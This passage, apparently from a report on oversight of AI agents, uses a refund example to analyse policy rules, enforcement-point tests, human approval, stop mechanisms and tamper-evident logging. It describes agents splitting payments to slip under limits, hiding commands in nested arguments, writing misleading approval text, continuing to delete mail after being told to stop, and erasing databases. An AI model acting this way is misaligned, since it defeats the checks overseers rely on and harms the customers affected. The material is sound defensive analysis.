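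A refund can get a verdict of "complied" and still be wrong. If a manager approved a 1,200-euro refund to the wrong account, the payment complied with P7, but the customer didn't receive it.

### Rules about a sequence of actions

P7 applies to each payment separately, so agent B could avoid it by splitting the refund. Kaptein and colleagues argue that many of the violations companies worry about similarly consist of steps that break no rule individually. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a customer database and to send email, but an email sent after reading the database might leak its contents.

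They therefore write a rule as a function with four inputs:

π(A, P, s, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

A is the agent, P is the sequence of steps it has taken so far, and s is the proposed next step. Σ is the shared state, the facts that the policy engine keeps about all the company's agents. The result is the probability that the next step would break the rule. For most practical rules, it is 0 or 1. Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent and the type of action.

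Suppose the company adds rule P8, which requires approval when refunds to one customer total more than 1,000 euros in a day. Agent B now tries to send three refunds of 400 euros.

| Refund | Limit of 500 euros per payment | Customer's total for the day | Daily limit of 1,000 euros | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 400 euros | Within limit | 400 euros | Within limit | Allow |
| Second, 400 euros | Within limit | 800 euros | Within limit | Allow |
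| Third, 400 euros | Within limit | 1,200 euros | Over limit | Ask a person |

If one copy of agent B sends all three refunds, the steps so far (P) are enough to calculate the total. If three copies send one refund each, no copy's own history shows a violation, and only the shared state shows that the total would reach 1,200 euros. To apply P8, the engine can keep a running total for each customer instead of rereading every past step. It should store that total with each decision so that an auditor can repeat the calculation.

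The shared state can be out of date when agents work at the same time. Suppose the customer has received 400 euros and two copies of agent B each request another 400. If both checks read the old total, both calculate 800 euros and allow the payment, and the customer receives a total of 1,200. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that the system they describe could miss violations in this way. For money, the usual remedy is to add the requested amount to the total as part of the check, so that the second check starts from 800 euros. Checks on the same customer then have to wait for each other, which slows them slightly.

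Missing events are more dangerous for P8 than missing fields. If the log contains only two of the three refunds, every required field may be present, and the auditor will calculate a total of 800 euros and conclude that agent B complied. The proposition does not cover this case because it concerns only fields missing from the records of relevant steps. The auditor should compare the log with the payment service's ledger before trusting any total.

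The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes several research systems that already check sequences. Some look for patterns in graphs of agents' interactions, and others check the order of calls and how values move between them. Like simpler checks, these systems work only on the calls they observe.

Adding up payments is also much easier than tracking what an agent has learned. Surapani and colleagues point out that an assistant with access to someone's calendar, location, email and contacts could infer a relationship that none of those sources reveals alone. They call limiting such combinations one of the main unsolved problems. A company could forbid an agent from using all four sources in one task, but that would prevent a lot of useful work.

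Kaptein and colleagues go further and combine the results of all the rules into one score, the probability that the next step breaks at least one of them:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

Combining the scores this way is harder to justify. Ten rules that each return 0.1 give a combined score of about 0.65, so the engine might block an action that no single rule came close to blocking. The formula also treats the rules as independent, so two rules about the same danger would count it twice. Kaptein and colleagues recognise the first problem, and admit that current systems treat these numbers as measures of severity because nobody has enough data to turn them into real probabilities. Their paper reports no experiments, and all three work for a company that is developing such an engine. For payments, rules that return only 0 or 1 are easier to explain to a customer and to audit.

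An agent could still keep each day's total under 1,000 euros by spreading the refunds over a week. The company could add a weekly limit, but some pattern will always fall just inside the rules. The recorded sequence at least lets a person notice such a pattern later.

### What the Aegis tests found

In *AEGIS*, Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) built and tested an enforcement point that checks agents' tool calls. Their program, Aegis, intercepts each call, extracts the text from its arguments and searches that text for 22 suspicious patterns, such as commands that delete database tables. It then applies the company's own rules. After these checks, it allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person.

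The researchers first tested Aegis against 48 attacks in seven categories, drawing on published lists of attack techniques and earlier test sets. Aegis stopped all 48 before they took effect. Some attacks hid a harmful command inside nested arguments. Aegis found commands 9 and 20 levels down, and treated one at 50 levels as suspicious because it was too deep to read.

In the second test, Aegis wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. All six were ordinary database queries containing "or", a word that attackers also use to make databases return more than they should. An agent might write a query like this to find complaints that are open or reopened. At the same rate, a batch of 200 calls would produce two or three false alarms, though the number would depend heavily on how many were database queries.

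Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds to 99% of them. Users wouldn't notice this, because a model often takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. The test used a local installation, and a gateway in another data centre would be slower. Microsoft's *Securing MCP a control plane for agent tool execution* reports that its own product evaluates typical rules in less than a millisecond, but that figure covers only the evaluation. Delay doesn't seem to be a good reason to go without an enforcement point.

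The perfect score against the 48 attacks is much weaker evidence. The people who designed the patterns also chose the attacks, so the test mostly shows that Aegis recognises the techniques they had in mind. Even if the attacks had been a random sample of real ones, a program that misses 6% of attacks would have about a one in 20 chance of stopping all 48. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that Aegis may miss new variants and needs larger and more varied tests. Nian and colleagues, who include Yuan and Zhao, cite these results and acknowledge that their evidence comes from their own tools.

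*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) describes a rule-based guard for coding agents that at first blocked 124 of 132 test attacks. The researchers then added rules for the gaps they had found, and the guard blocked all 132. The new rules improved the guard, but the second score is weak evidence of how well it would block attacks that the researchers hadn't seen.

Test sets made by other people give a better idea of what to expect. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, reports that on two such sets, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a system called Agent-Sentry stopped 94.3% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and let 95.1% of harmless runs through. Its false-alarm rate per run isn't directly comparable with Aegis's rate per call, because a run contains many calls. If Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2% of calls independently,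 it would interrupt about 6% of runs with five calls each.

None of these results shows whether an enforcement point would have stopped Maria's refund. A payment of 1,200 euros to the wrong account contains no suspicious text, so the patterns in Aegis would not catch it. The company would have to add P7 as a rule of its own, which Aegis allows. P8 would be harder to enforce, because Aegis applies its rules to one call at a time. The only check it describes across several calls is a limit of 100 requests a minute for each agent, which three refunds would not reach.

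A check made before an action starts also can't respond to changes during the action. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, tested this with simulated robots. Over 1,000 trials, their system intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during an action, the robots still continued unsafely in 22.2% of cases, compared with 100% without the system. A refund finishes too quickly for this to matter much, but an agent that spends an hour exporting customer records should face further checks during the export.

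### Duties such as "act fairly"

All the rules so far are structural, which is Nian and colleagues' term for rules that a machine can decide from recorded fields. Other rules depend on meaning, such as a ban on disclosing information that could identify a customer. A program can search for names and account numbers, but a town, an illness and a date of purchase might together identify someone just as well. A rule such as "Treat complainants fairly" is even harder to check, because people who have all the facts can still disagree about what is fair.

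An audit can still help with such duties. The company can first separate out the parts a machine can check. For example, it might require agents to answer every complaint within five working days and give a reason for each refusal. Breaking these rules would be good evidence of unfair treatment, but following them wouldn't prove fairness, since an agent could answer on time and still refuse for a bad reason.

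An auditor can also look for patterns across many cases. Suppose agent B gives full refunds to 150 of 200 customers who write fluently (75%) and to 110 of 200 who make many language mistakes (55%). That difference is very unlikely to be chance, but the two groups may have complained about different things, so the auditor should compare similar complaints before accusing anyone. If the auditor had only Maria's 40 complaints, the same percentages would be 15 of 20 and 11 of 20, and chance could easily explain the difference.

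People have to judge individual cases. Two reviewers could read the same sample of complaints separately, using written criteria, and record their reasons. If they usually agree, the company has a reasonable basis for acting on their findings. If they don't, the criteria probably need revising. Either way, the report should present the result as a judgment by named people and keep it separate from verdicts on rules like P7.

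A language model could help with the volume. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a design in which ordinary code checks every call against a plan for the task, and a reasoning model examines only the calls the code flags. A company could do something similar with complaints. But the model might give a different answer to the same complaint the next day, so the company should record the model's original answer and version, and let a person decide the serious cases.

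An auditor can't compare how agent B treats different groups unless some record shows which group each customer belongs to. The complaint shows whether a customer makes language mistakes, as long as the company still has it. The company usually has no record of customers' ethnicity or disability, and often has good reasons not to create one. It could ask a sample of customers to volunteer this information for the audit alone, although those who agree may not be typical.

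## Human approval and intervention

Suppose the records show that a person did approve the refund. Maria's employer sent her every refund in the batch for approval, not just those above 500 euros, and she approved all 40 in two minutes. Each request showed the customer's name and the amount, but not the account that would receive the money. A policy engine would find an approval for the 1,200-euro refund and mark the payment as compliant with rule P7.

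It is less clear that anyone oversaw the payment. That depends on whom the company asked to approve it, what that person saw and decided (question 9), and who could have stopped or reversed it (question 10).

### Four forms of oversight

A person can approve each action, approve a plan in advance, watch the agent with the power to stop it, or review its work afterwards. Each form needs different information and a different control:

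| Form | What the person must see | What the company must record | Where the control has to sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | The exact action, its effect, and why the system is asking | The request, the display and the answer | Policy layer: the enforcement point holds the action until someone answers |
| Approving a plan | The limits of the plan, and what falls outside them | The approved text, and which actions relied on it | Policy layer: software checks every action against the plan |
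| Watching | Current and pending actions, soon enough to react | Alerts, stop orders, and when each stop took effect | Execution and identity layers: the stop reaches the running agents and their credentials |
| Reviewing afterwards | The original request, the actions and their results | Who reviewed which cases, what they found and what they corrected | Execution layer: the affected service can reverse the action |

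Companies can combine these forms, as experienced users of coding agents already do. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 developers, who set limits before a task, planned it with the agent, monitored the work and reviewed the result. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own employer, so the interviews don't show how common these habits are elsewhere.

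When a person approves each action, the gateway should write the approval request from the payment details. If agent B writes the request, Maria may approve a false description, such as "refund to the customer's confirmed account". *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which sets out design rules for the software that runs agents, recommends showing the software's own reason for requesting approval before any text from the agent. European rules for remote payments are a good model for what the request should contain. Under these rules, the payer must see the amount and the payee, and the approval becomes invalid if either changes (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, *Approve What, Exactly?*, 2026).

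Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one. Maria could approve refunds of up to 500 euros each for 40 specific customers, paid only to the account on file. The gateway would allow those refunds but require her separate approval for a refund of 1,200 euros. This works only if the plan sets limits that software can check.

An "always allow" button is a poor substitute for a plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that such buttons silently widen the scope of trust. If Maria clicks one to clear her queue, she may switch off P7 for every later refund. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, similarly concludes that permission systems shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because those approvals may only reflect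 fatigue.

Watching an agent can help when it works slowly enough to follow. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested people on websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for these designs when they supervised an agent, but they paid less attention to the rest of the page. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missing actions because the screen changed too quickly. According to *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), some developers supervise other agents or do something unrelated while they wait, so a company that relies on watching needs alerts to call them back.

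Reviewing work afterwards can't prevent an error, and agents can produce more work than people can read. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a practitioner who reported that a week's code had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. Checking a sample saves time but can easily miss a rare error. If one of the 40 refunds is wrong, a random sample of ten has a 25% chance of including it. A program could compare all 40 payees' account numbers with the customer database, and people could then examine the mismatches.

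### What an approval record needs

An entry that reads "approved by Maria" is too little to judge the approval. The record should contain at least these fields:

| Field | In the refund case | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Person asked and person who answered | Maria, through her own approval login | Check that she was entitled to approve and that nobody answered for her |
| Reason for asking | P7, with its version number | See which rule required the approval |
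| Display | Customer's name and 1,200 euros, but no payee | Establish what she could have judged |
| Time shown and time answered | 13:57:58 and 13:58:01 | Calculate that she had three seconds |
| Decision | Approved without changes | Distinguish approval from refusal, correction or silence |
| Exact action | Hash of the full request, including the payee | Check that the gateway sent the same request |
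| Scope and expiry | This payment, once, until 14:10 | Detect a reused or expired approval |

The record needs separate fields for what the approver saw and the exact action, because the two can differ. In this case, the hash covers an account number that Maria never saw. The record can prove that the gateway sent the payment attached to her approval, but it would be misleading to say that she approved the account.

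Kodathala and colleagues examined ten agent runtimes, the software in which agents run, and judged that none produces an approval record that an outsider can verify. They were able to test whether an action could change after someone had approved it in eight of the runtimes, and in four it could. In their own design, the approver signs a hash of the action with a key held on a phone. This ties the approval to one action, but they acknowledge that the signature doesn't prove what the screen displayed.

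The record also has to distinguish a refusal from an unanswered request. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes a program that answers "cancel" to an open request as it shuts down, which the system later treats as a refusal. If this happened often, Maria would appear to have rejected far more requests than she did. Salerno and colleagues also distinguish rejecting a single action from rejecting the whole approach. If Maria refuses one refund because agent B took the account number from a complaint, she probably wants it to stop doing that in the other 39 cases too.

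An approval record can name the wrong approver. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a financial technology startup, could not establish whether agents had submitted any of 259 approvals recorded under engineers' accounts. One engineer reported that agents drafted the reviews and the engineer decided what to post. That may have been a real decision, but the account records can't confirm it. Approvals should therefore require a login or key that the agents can't use.

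The settings for requesting approval can also have gaps. In Cheng and colleagues' example of an email agent, the settings specify who must approve, what kind of answer to request, when to ask and through which channel, but not what the approver must see. A company could follow them exactly and still send Maria an approval screen that doesn't show the payee.

### Whether Maria's approvals count as oversight

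Maria's approvals clearly don't count as oversight of the payee, because she could not have noticed the wrong account however carefully she read the screen. They might count as oversight of the amount, since she could see that 1,200 euros was unusually high and could have refused it. But she spent an average of three seconds on each request, which leaves little time to compare an amount with a complaint.

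Maria's speed alone doesn't prove she was careless. She may have read all the complaints that morning, and a 20-euro refund for a broken lamp doesn't need much thought. The company could also defend a screen that didn't show payees if the payment service accepted only accounts on file. It would then rely on that check for the payee and on Maria for the amount, and the record should show this division.

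*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends several measurements for deciding whether approval has any effect, including how long approvers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, what the screen shows, and how well they judge a sample of cases. It also recommends planting wrong proposals among the real ones, with a block that stops them from taking effect. If people approve as a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the company's policy claims.

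The most useful test for Maria would be an occasional planted refund request with an obviously excessive amount, to see whether she refuses it. The company should tell its managers about these tests and use the results to fix the process first. If most managers approve the planted requests, the workload or the screen is probably at fault, and disciplining Maria would not help much.

### The evidence that approval degrades

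Researchers noticed this problem long before AI agents existed. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation often leaves people to monitor a machine, which they do poorly when little happens for long periods. Later research described automation bias, which overseers are now asked to keep in mind under Article 14 of the AI Act. Salerno and colleagues note that, in studies of Android phones, users paid limited attention to permission requests and often did not understand them.

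In August 2026, NIST warned that relying too heavily on human approval creates "a severe risk of consent fatigue". It compared the problem to attacks in which criminals send someone login requests until the person accepts one. If an agent asks too often, people can likewise learn to click "allow" just to keep working, and their approvals then no longer establish accountability. NIST pointed to approved "flight plans" for agents as one way to reduce requests.

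Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions, which suggests that they engage more with plans. However, they may reject a plan simply because they dislike it, so the figure doesn't show that they catch more errors.

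As users gain experience, they seem to move from approving an agent's actions to watching it work. In an earlier Anthropic study, reported in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Watching instead of approving may be reasonable for code that users can restore, but it would be a bad choice for payments that leave in seconds.

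In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, so developers who check code carefully don't necessarily check actions carefully. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Most of this gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Only 20% of all respondents reported logging or auditing agents' actions. The data are self-reported, and the sample was not representative.

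People may also not notice when their attention lapses. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports this from a preliminary study of 12 people's everyday use of AI. Maria's sincere statement that she checked every refund would therefore be weak evidence that she did.

Approval can fail even when reviewers aren't fatigued, if the request is hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the requests showed a command but not its effect on the files. Some reports involved both problems. The sample includes only cases that someone chose to report, so it can't show how often approval fails overall.

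Experiments test the approvers more directly because the researchers know which actions are wrong. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

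Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The company sells the product and used this result to justify making automated review the default, so an independent repeat would be valuable. The testers had no projects of their own at risk and would probably have been more careful at work. Part of the decline over a session could be because testers who click quickly may reach 50 requests more often. Still, the refusal rate was very low even at the start.

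The automated reviewer missed six commands that testers refused. Together, they would have stopped 943 commands, or about 90%, so the testers would have added almost nothing. But this doesn't settle how well people would do if they received only the few requests that a machine found suspicious. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. The records should list an automated approval as a policy decision, because no person made it.

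*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether rules set in advance work better. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the user's request, such as buying a 25-dollar airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve every action, another received only the requests that a model forwarded, and a third began by writing standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

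| Group | Out-of-scope actions blocked | Out-of-scope requests that participants approved |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 60% | 96 of 238 (40%) |
| Model handled routine actions | 54% | 142 of 308 (46%) |
| Set rules in advance | 40% | 133 of 199 (67%) |

The group with standing rules did worst, mainly because participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the out-of-scope requests. The comparison is weakened because Yan later recruited extra people only for this group, and because some participants may have been happy to buy the lounge pass even though nobody had asked for it. The difference between this group and the group with automated review was also not statistically reliable after correction.

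Yan's results are evidence against general rules such as "ask before spending money", but Yan didn't directly test a plan that fixes the amounts and payees for one task. The results suggest that such a plan should leave few decisions for later. Maria would be back to 40 requests if her plan required her approval for every refund. If the plan approved refunds of up to 500 euros to accounts on file in advance, she might receive only a few requests and could spend a minute on each.

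### Stopping a running agent

A reliable stop button works outside the model, through the software that runs the agent, the gateway that forwards its requests, or the service that accepts them. An order typed into the chat is just more text for the model to interpret, and the model may not follow it. Yan cites a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop.

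The speed of the stop determines how much damage it prevents:

further actions ≈ actions per second × (seconds to notice + seconds to order the stop + seconds until it takes effect)

Suppose agent B pays one refund every three seconds. If Maria notices an error after 30 seconds, takes 15 seconds to press the button, and the stop takes effect immediately, the agent will have paid about 15 more refunds. If the stop takes another minute to reach the payment service, it will have paid about 35. The company should measure these times in a drill. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends measuring how long a person takes to acknowledge an alert and to gain competent control, which is a stricter test than timing a button press.

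Revoking credentials is often slower than it appears. The authorization server can stop issuing agent B new tokens, but a payment service that checks only a token's signature and expiry time will accept the old one until it expires. With a ten-minute token, agent B could finish the whole batch. To prevent this, the payment service could check every token with the authorization server before it pays, or the gateway could immediately block all requests from that task.

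Stopping agent A doesn't necessarily stop agent B. If agent B runs as a separate program, it can continue with its own credentials, and so can any agent it has started. Stopping them all requires following the delegation chain downwards, ending each program and revoking each token derived from Maria's original grant. The agents also have to be prevented from starting replacements during this process. An agent that never appeared in the chain could keep running, though the gateway can still block its payments if they carry the same task identifier.

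A company can't shut down an agent that runs on another company's servers. It can withdraw the access it granted and ask the other company to stop the agent, so the contract should name a contact and a maximum response time. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) favours access that ends automatically when a task is complete. This limits what forgotten agents can do later, but it doesn't help if an error occurs halfway through the task.

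*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* requires a stop to withdraw every open approval request so that the system refuses any later answer. Otherwise, if Maria stops the task while a refund is waiting for her approval, a colleague might approve it ten minutes later and release the payment. The stop record should list which actions finished, which never started, and which have an unknown result. Without this list, whoever restarts the batch could pay some customers twice.

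### Reversing an action

Some actions are easier to undo than others. If agent B changes a customer's address, the company can restore the old one as long as it has a record of it. A payment is harder to reverse, because the company may need the recipient's bank, and often the recipient, to return the money. If agent B emails a customer's medical details to a stranger, the company can't undo the disclosure.

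Companies should choose controls for an action by considering how it could be reversed. Reviewing an address change afterwards may be enough. A payment should be checked before it is sent, and a short delay can make it easier to stop. If the payment service held refunds above 500 euros for 30 minutes, Maria could cancel one during that time without having to recover any money. The customer would wait slightly longer, which seems reasonable for large refunds.

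Backups can make a deletion reversible, but only if the agent can't delete them too. As an example of an irreversible error, Dhanorkar and colleagues mention a Replit coding agent that erased databases. A company that uses agents should test that it can restore its data, because an untested backup may be incomplete.

A reversal also needs its own record of who ordered it, which action it reversed and what the result was. If the company corrects the refund by overwriting the first entry, nobody can later count how often agent B made this mistake. The correction may need approval as well, since a second payment of 1,200 euros could go to the wrong account for the same reason as the first.

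### The dispute over naming one person

Many companies want one named person to answer for each agent, with good reason. If five departments share responsibility for an agent that issues refunds, each can assume that another is checking its work, and a customer may be passed between them for weeks. A named person has a reason to demand better screens, fewer requests and a working stop button before agreeing to the role. Kurtz and Krawiecka argue that most organisations can't say who is responsible when their AI systems cause harm, and they treat every handover between agents as a possible gap in accountability.

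The main objection is that the named person may take the blame without having any control. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Maria's name is on the approval, but someone else chose to send her 40 requests, left the payee off the screen and connected the agents to the payment system. If the company disciplines her and changes nothing else, the next manager will probably make the same mistake.

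Defenders of assigning a named overseer can argue that this person should have more power. The AI Act also requires overseers of high-risk systems to have authority, but formal authority isn't enough. A manager may have the right to stop an agent but no time to watch it, or may know that stopping it will ruin the department's monthly figures.

It helps to separate the duty to answer for a mistake from fault for it. The company could name one owner for the refund agents, who must respond to the customer, explain what happened and get the mistake corrected. The owner should be senior enough to change the screen, limit the number of requests and take the agents out of service. Maria would answer only for decisions she had the information and time to make. She might bear some responsibility for not questioning 1,200 euros, but not for an account number the company never showed her.

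This division risks letting everyone blame somebody else again, but a single owner with a duty to answer reduces that risk, and the approval record makes it harder for the owner to blame Maria. In a small company, the owner, the approver and the administrator may all be the same person. In *Who Approved This?*, the author directed the agents, held administrator rights and kept no record of which acceptance decisions he or she had made personally. Naming that person as the owner would be easy, but someone else would have to check the decisions.

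## Verification: whether the record can be trusted

Suppose the agents' log shows that agent B refunded 1,200 euros at 14:02 and that nobody approved it. An administrator who wants to protect a colleague deletes a zero, changing the amount to 120 euros. A refund of that size needs no approval under P7, so an auditor who reads the log the next day will conclude that agent B complied.

Question 11 is whether the record is complete and unaltered, and question 12 is whether an outsider can check it. A company can protect its log in several ways, and the stronger ones leave fewer people able to cheat:

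| Kind of log | What it adds | Who could still change it unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Editable log | Nothing: it is an ordinary file or database table | Anyone with write access |
| Append-only log | The storage software accepts new records but refuses changes and deletions | An administrator who controls the storage |
| Hash chain | Each record depends mathematically on all the earlier ones | Anyone who can rewrite the rest of the chain |
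| Signed records | Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid record | Whoever controls both the key and the log |
| Transparency log | Another party keeps proof of what the log contained at a given time | The company and that party, if they work together |

An append-only log would stop most employees from altering past entries, and a small company may need nothing more for its own purposes. But an outside auditor sees the log only as it stands today, and has to trust that nobody at the company switched off the protection earlier.

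### How a hash chain reveals a change

The same data always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change gives a completely different one. In a hash chain, the software computes each new hash from the previous hash and the new record:

h(n) = H(h(n−1) ‖ r(n))

H is the hash function, r(n) is the new record, and h(n−1) is the previous hash. The sign ‖ means the software joins the two before hashing them. The chain starts from a fixed value, h(0).

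Here are three records of the refund. The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones, which usually have 64 characters.

| n | Record | Stored hash | Hash after 1,200 becomes 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:01:50, agent A asks agent B to settle complaint 17 | 3fa2 | 3fa2 |
| 2 | 14:02:07, agent B requests a refund of 1,200 euros | 91c7 | d05e |
| 3 | 14:02:08, the payment service replies "completed" | 5b18 | 7e43 |

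If the administrator changes only the amount, an auditor who recomputes the hashes gets d05e for record 2, where the log has 91c7. If the administrator also replaces 91c7 with d05e, record 2 matches but record 3 no longer does, because its hash depends on record 2's hash. To hide the change, the administrator has to replace every hash from record 2 to the end of the log.

In Sharif's logging format, each record contains the hash of the whole previous record, so the newest record has no protection until another follows it. Each session should therefore end with a closing record that contains a hash covering all the earlier records.

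A broken chain shows that something changed and where the mismatch starts, but not what the record contained before. The auditor would need a backup or the payment service's ledger to learn that the amount was 1,200 euros. Somebody also has to check the chain regularly, or a change could go unnoticed until the backups have expired.

### What a chain alone misses

An administrator with full access to a hash chain can rebuild all of it, since a computer can recompute thousands of hashes in well under a second. Replacing the hashes 91c7 and 5b18 with d05e and 7e43 would make the altered log consistent.

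The remedy is to give the latest hash to an outside witness, such as the company's auditor. If the auditor received 5b18 at 15:00, a log that now has 7e43 at record 3 must have changed since then. The witness needs only the hashes, so the company doesn't have to disclose any complaints. A time-stamping authority, which signs a hash together with the time it arrived, can also serve as the witness. Sharif's format has an optional field for its stamp. The stamp proves that the record existed by that time, though the refund could have happened earlier.

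The company that owns the log can also delete records from the end. The first two records form a valid chain without record 3, so the company could delete everything after 14:02:07 and claim that the payment service never replied. A witness who knows that the log had three records by 15:00 would notice. Neither remedy protects records written after the company's last report to the witness, so for payments, reporting every few minutes seems worthwhile.

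Finally, someone may never write a record. If the company switches off logging for ten minutes, the chain continues from the last record when logging resumes, and every hash is correct. Numbering the records doesn't help, because the next record takes the next number. A witness doesn't help either, because nobody can compute a hash of a record that was never written.

This gap can be found only by comparing the log with another source, such as the payment service's ledger. The comparison is most convincing when a different company runs the payment service. It can't cover actions that no outside system records.

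### Signatures depend on who holds the key

Digital signatures make it harder to rebuild a hash chain after altering a record. The recording software signs each record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the private key, an administrator who edits the database can recompute the hashes but can't sign the altered record.

This protection disappears if the same administrator can use the key, so it matters a lot which program signs and who controls it. Sharif's draft lets an agent with little or no verified identity write and sign its own records, but recommends a separate recorder with its own key for agents that an authority has verified. Sharif argues that such a recorder has no incentive to omit or alter anything. This is too optimistic if one company runs both the agent and the recorder, because the company may have a strong incentive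 to do so.

Two signatures protect a record better than one if different parties hold the keys. In the design by Kaul and colleagues, the agent and the service that checks its actions both sign a receipt for each decision, so neither could alter the receipt alone. However, the design assumes that the service's keys and those of the agent's owner are safe, and that a tamper-evident store for the receipts already exists.

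Some systems use a simpler method that only the company can check. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes an open-source governance system that mixes a secret key into every hash of its chain. Someone without the key can't rebuild the chain, but the same key both creates and checks the hashes. If the company gave a customer the key to verify her refund, she could also forge records. Quadri assumes that the company running the system is trustworthy, and leaves verification by outsiders to a later version. The method protects well against a dishonest employee but does little for a customer who distrusts the company.

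### A log run by another party

A transparency log is an append-only register, usually run by another party, that proves a record existed at a given time. The method already works at very large scale for website certificates, which let a browser check which site it has reached. Public logs list these certificates so that others can discover any that an authority should never have issued.

For the refund, the company would send the log's operator a signed statement containing a hash of the record. The operator would add the statement to the log and return a signed receipt. Kuehlewind and Birkholz point out that the company then can't deny that the record existed, or what it contained when the company registered it. The company could give the customer a copy of the receipt so that she wouldn't depend on the company to keep it.

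The log's operator could still cheat by showing the customer one version and the auditor another. The customer and auditor can detect this, but only if they compare the latest hash each received. For cases where an operator might be compromised, Kuehlewind and Birkholz recommend registering each record in several logs and checking that the logs agree.

### Why a proof needs only about 20 hashes

With a plain hash chain, a customer who wants to connect the record of her refund to the latest hash would need every record after hers, including other people's complaints. Transparency logs avoid this with a Merkle tree, in which the software hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until only one hash, called the root, remains.

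Suppose the log has four records, with hashes a, b, c and d:

- p = H(a ‖ b)
- q = H(c ‖ d)
- root = H(p ‖ q)

The customer's refund is the second record. The company gives her the record and two hashes, a and q. She computes b from the record, then p from a and b, then the root from p and q. If the root she computes matches the one that the outside log published, her record is in the log. She learns nothing about the other three refunds except the two hashes.

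For a log of n records, the proof needs about log₂(n) hashes, so doubling the log adds only one hash. A log of 10,000 records needs 14 hashes, and a log of a million needs about 20. At 32 bytes each, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes.

A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's log, unchanged and in the same order. A witness can therefore confirm, without storing any records, that the company has only added new ones. But the customer's proof covers only her own record, so someone with access to the whole log still has to check for duplicates, such as a second refund.

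Suppliers have started to include Merkle trees in their plans for agents' records. Microsoft's draft *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, for its agent governance toolkit, includes an audit log built with them.

### Attestation shows which software wrote the record

A valid signature proves that someone used the gateway's key, but not that the gateway's software is unchanged. Suppose a developer installs a modified version that doesn't record refunds above 1,000 euros. It uses the same key, so every record it does write has a valid signature.

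Attestation is signed evidence of which software produced a record, and in what configuration. Its strongest form relies on hardware. A security chip in the machine hashes the software as it loads and signs the result with a key that the software can't read. A verifier compares this hash with the hash of the approved version. A modified gateway would produce a different hash, and the auditor would know not to rely on its records.

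Attestation complements a transparency log, because the log's receipt shows when a record existed but not which software produced it. Kuehlewind and Birkholz let a record carry both a receipt and an attestation. They also accept much weaker forms of attestation, down to a program's signed statement about itself, which a program built to deceive could produce just as easily. An auditor should therefore ask what kind of attestation a supplier offers. If a record has no attestation, Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest recording that.

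Even hardware-backed attestation requires the auditor to trust the maker of the chip. Someone must also have examined the approved version of the software, because the chip will attest to it even if it is full of errors. Attestation is also hard to apply to the model behind agent B if the model runs on a supplier's servers. The company could attest to its own gateway, but only the supplier could provide evidence about the model.

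### An unaltered record can still be false

These methods can all show that a record came from the stated source and that nobody has changed it since, but none shows that the record was true when written. If agent B took the account number from the complaint but its software recorded "account on file", the hash chain will preserve the false entry.

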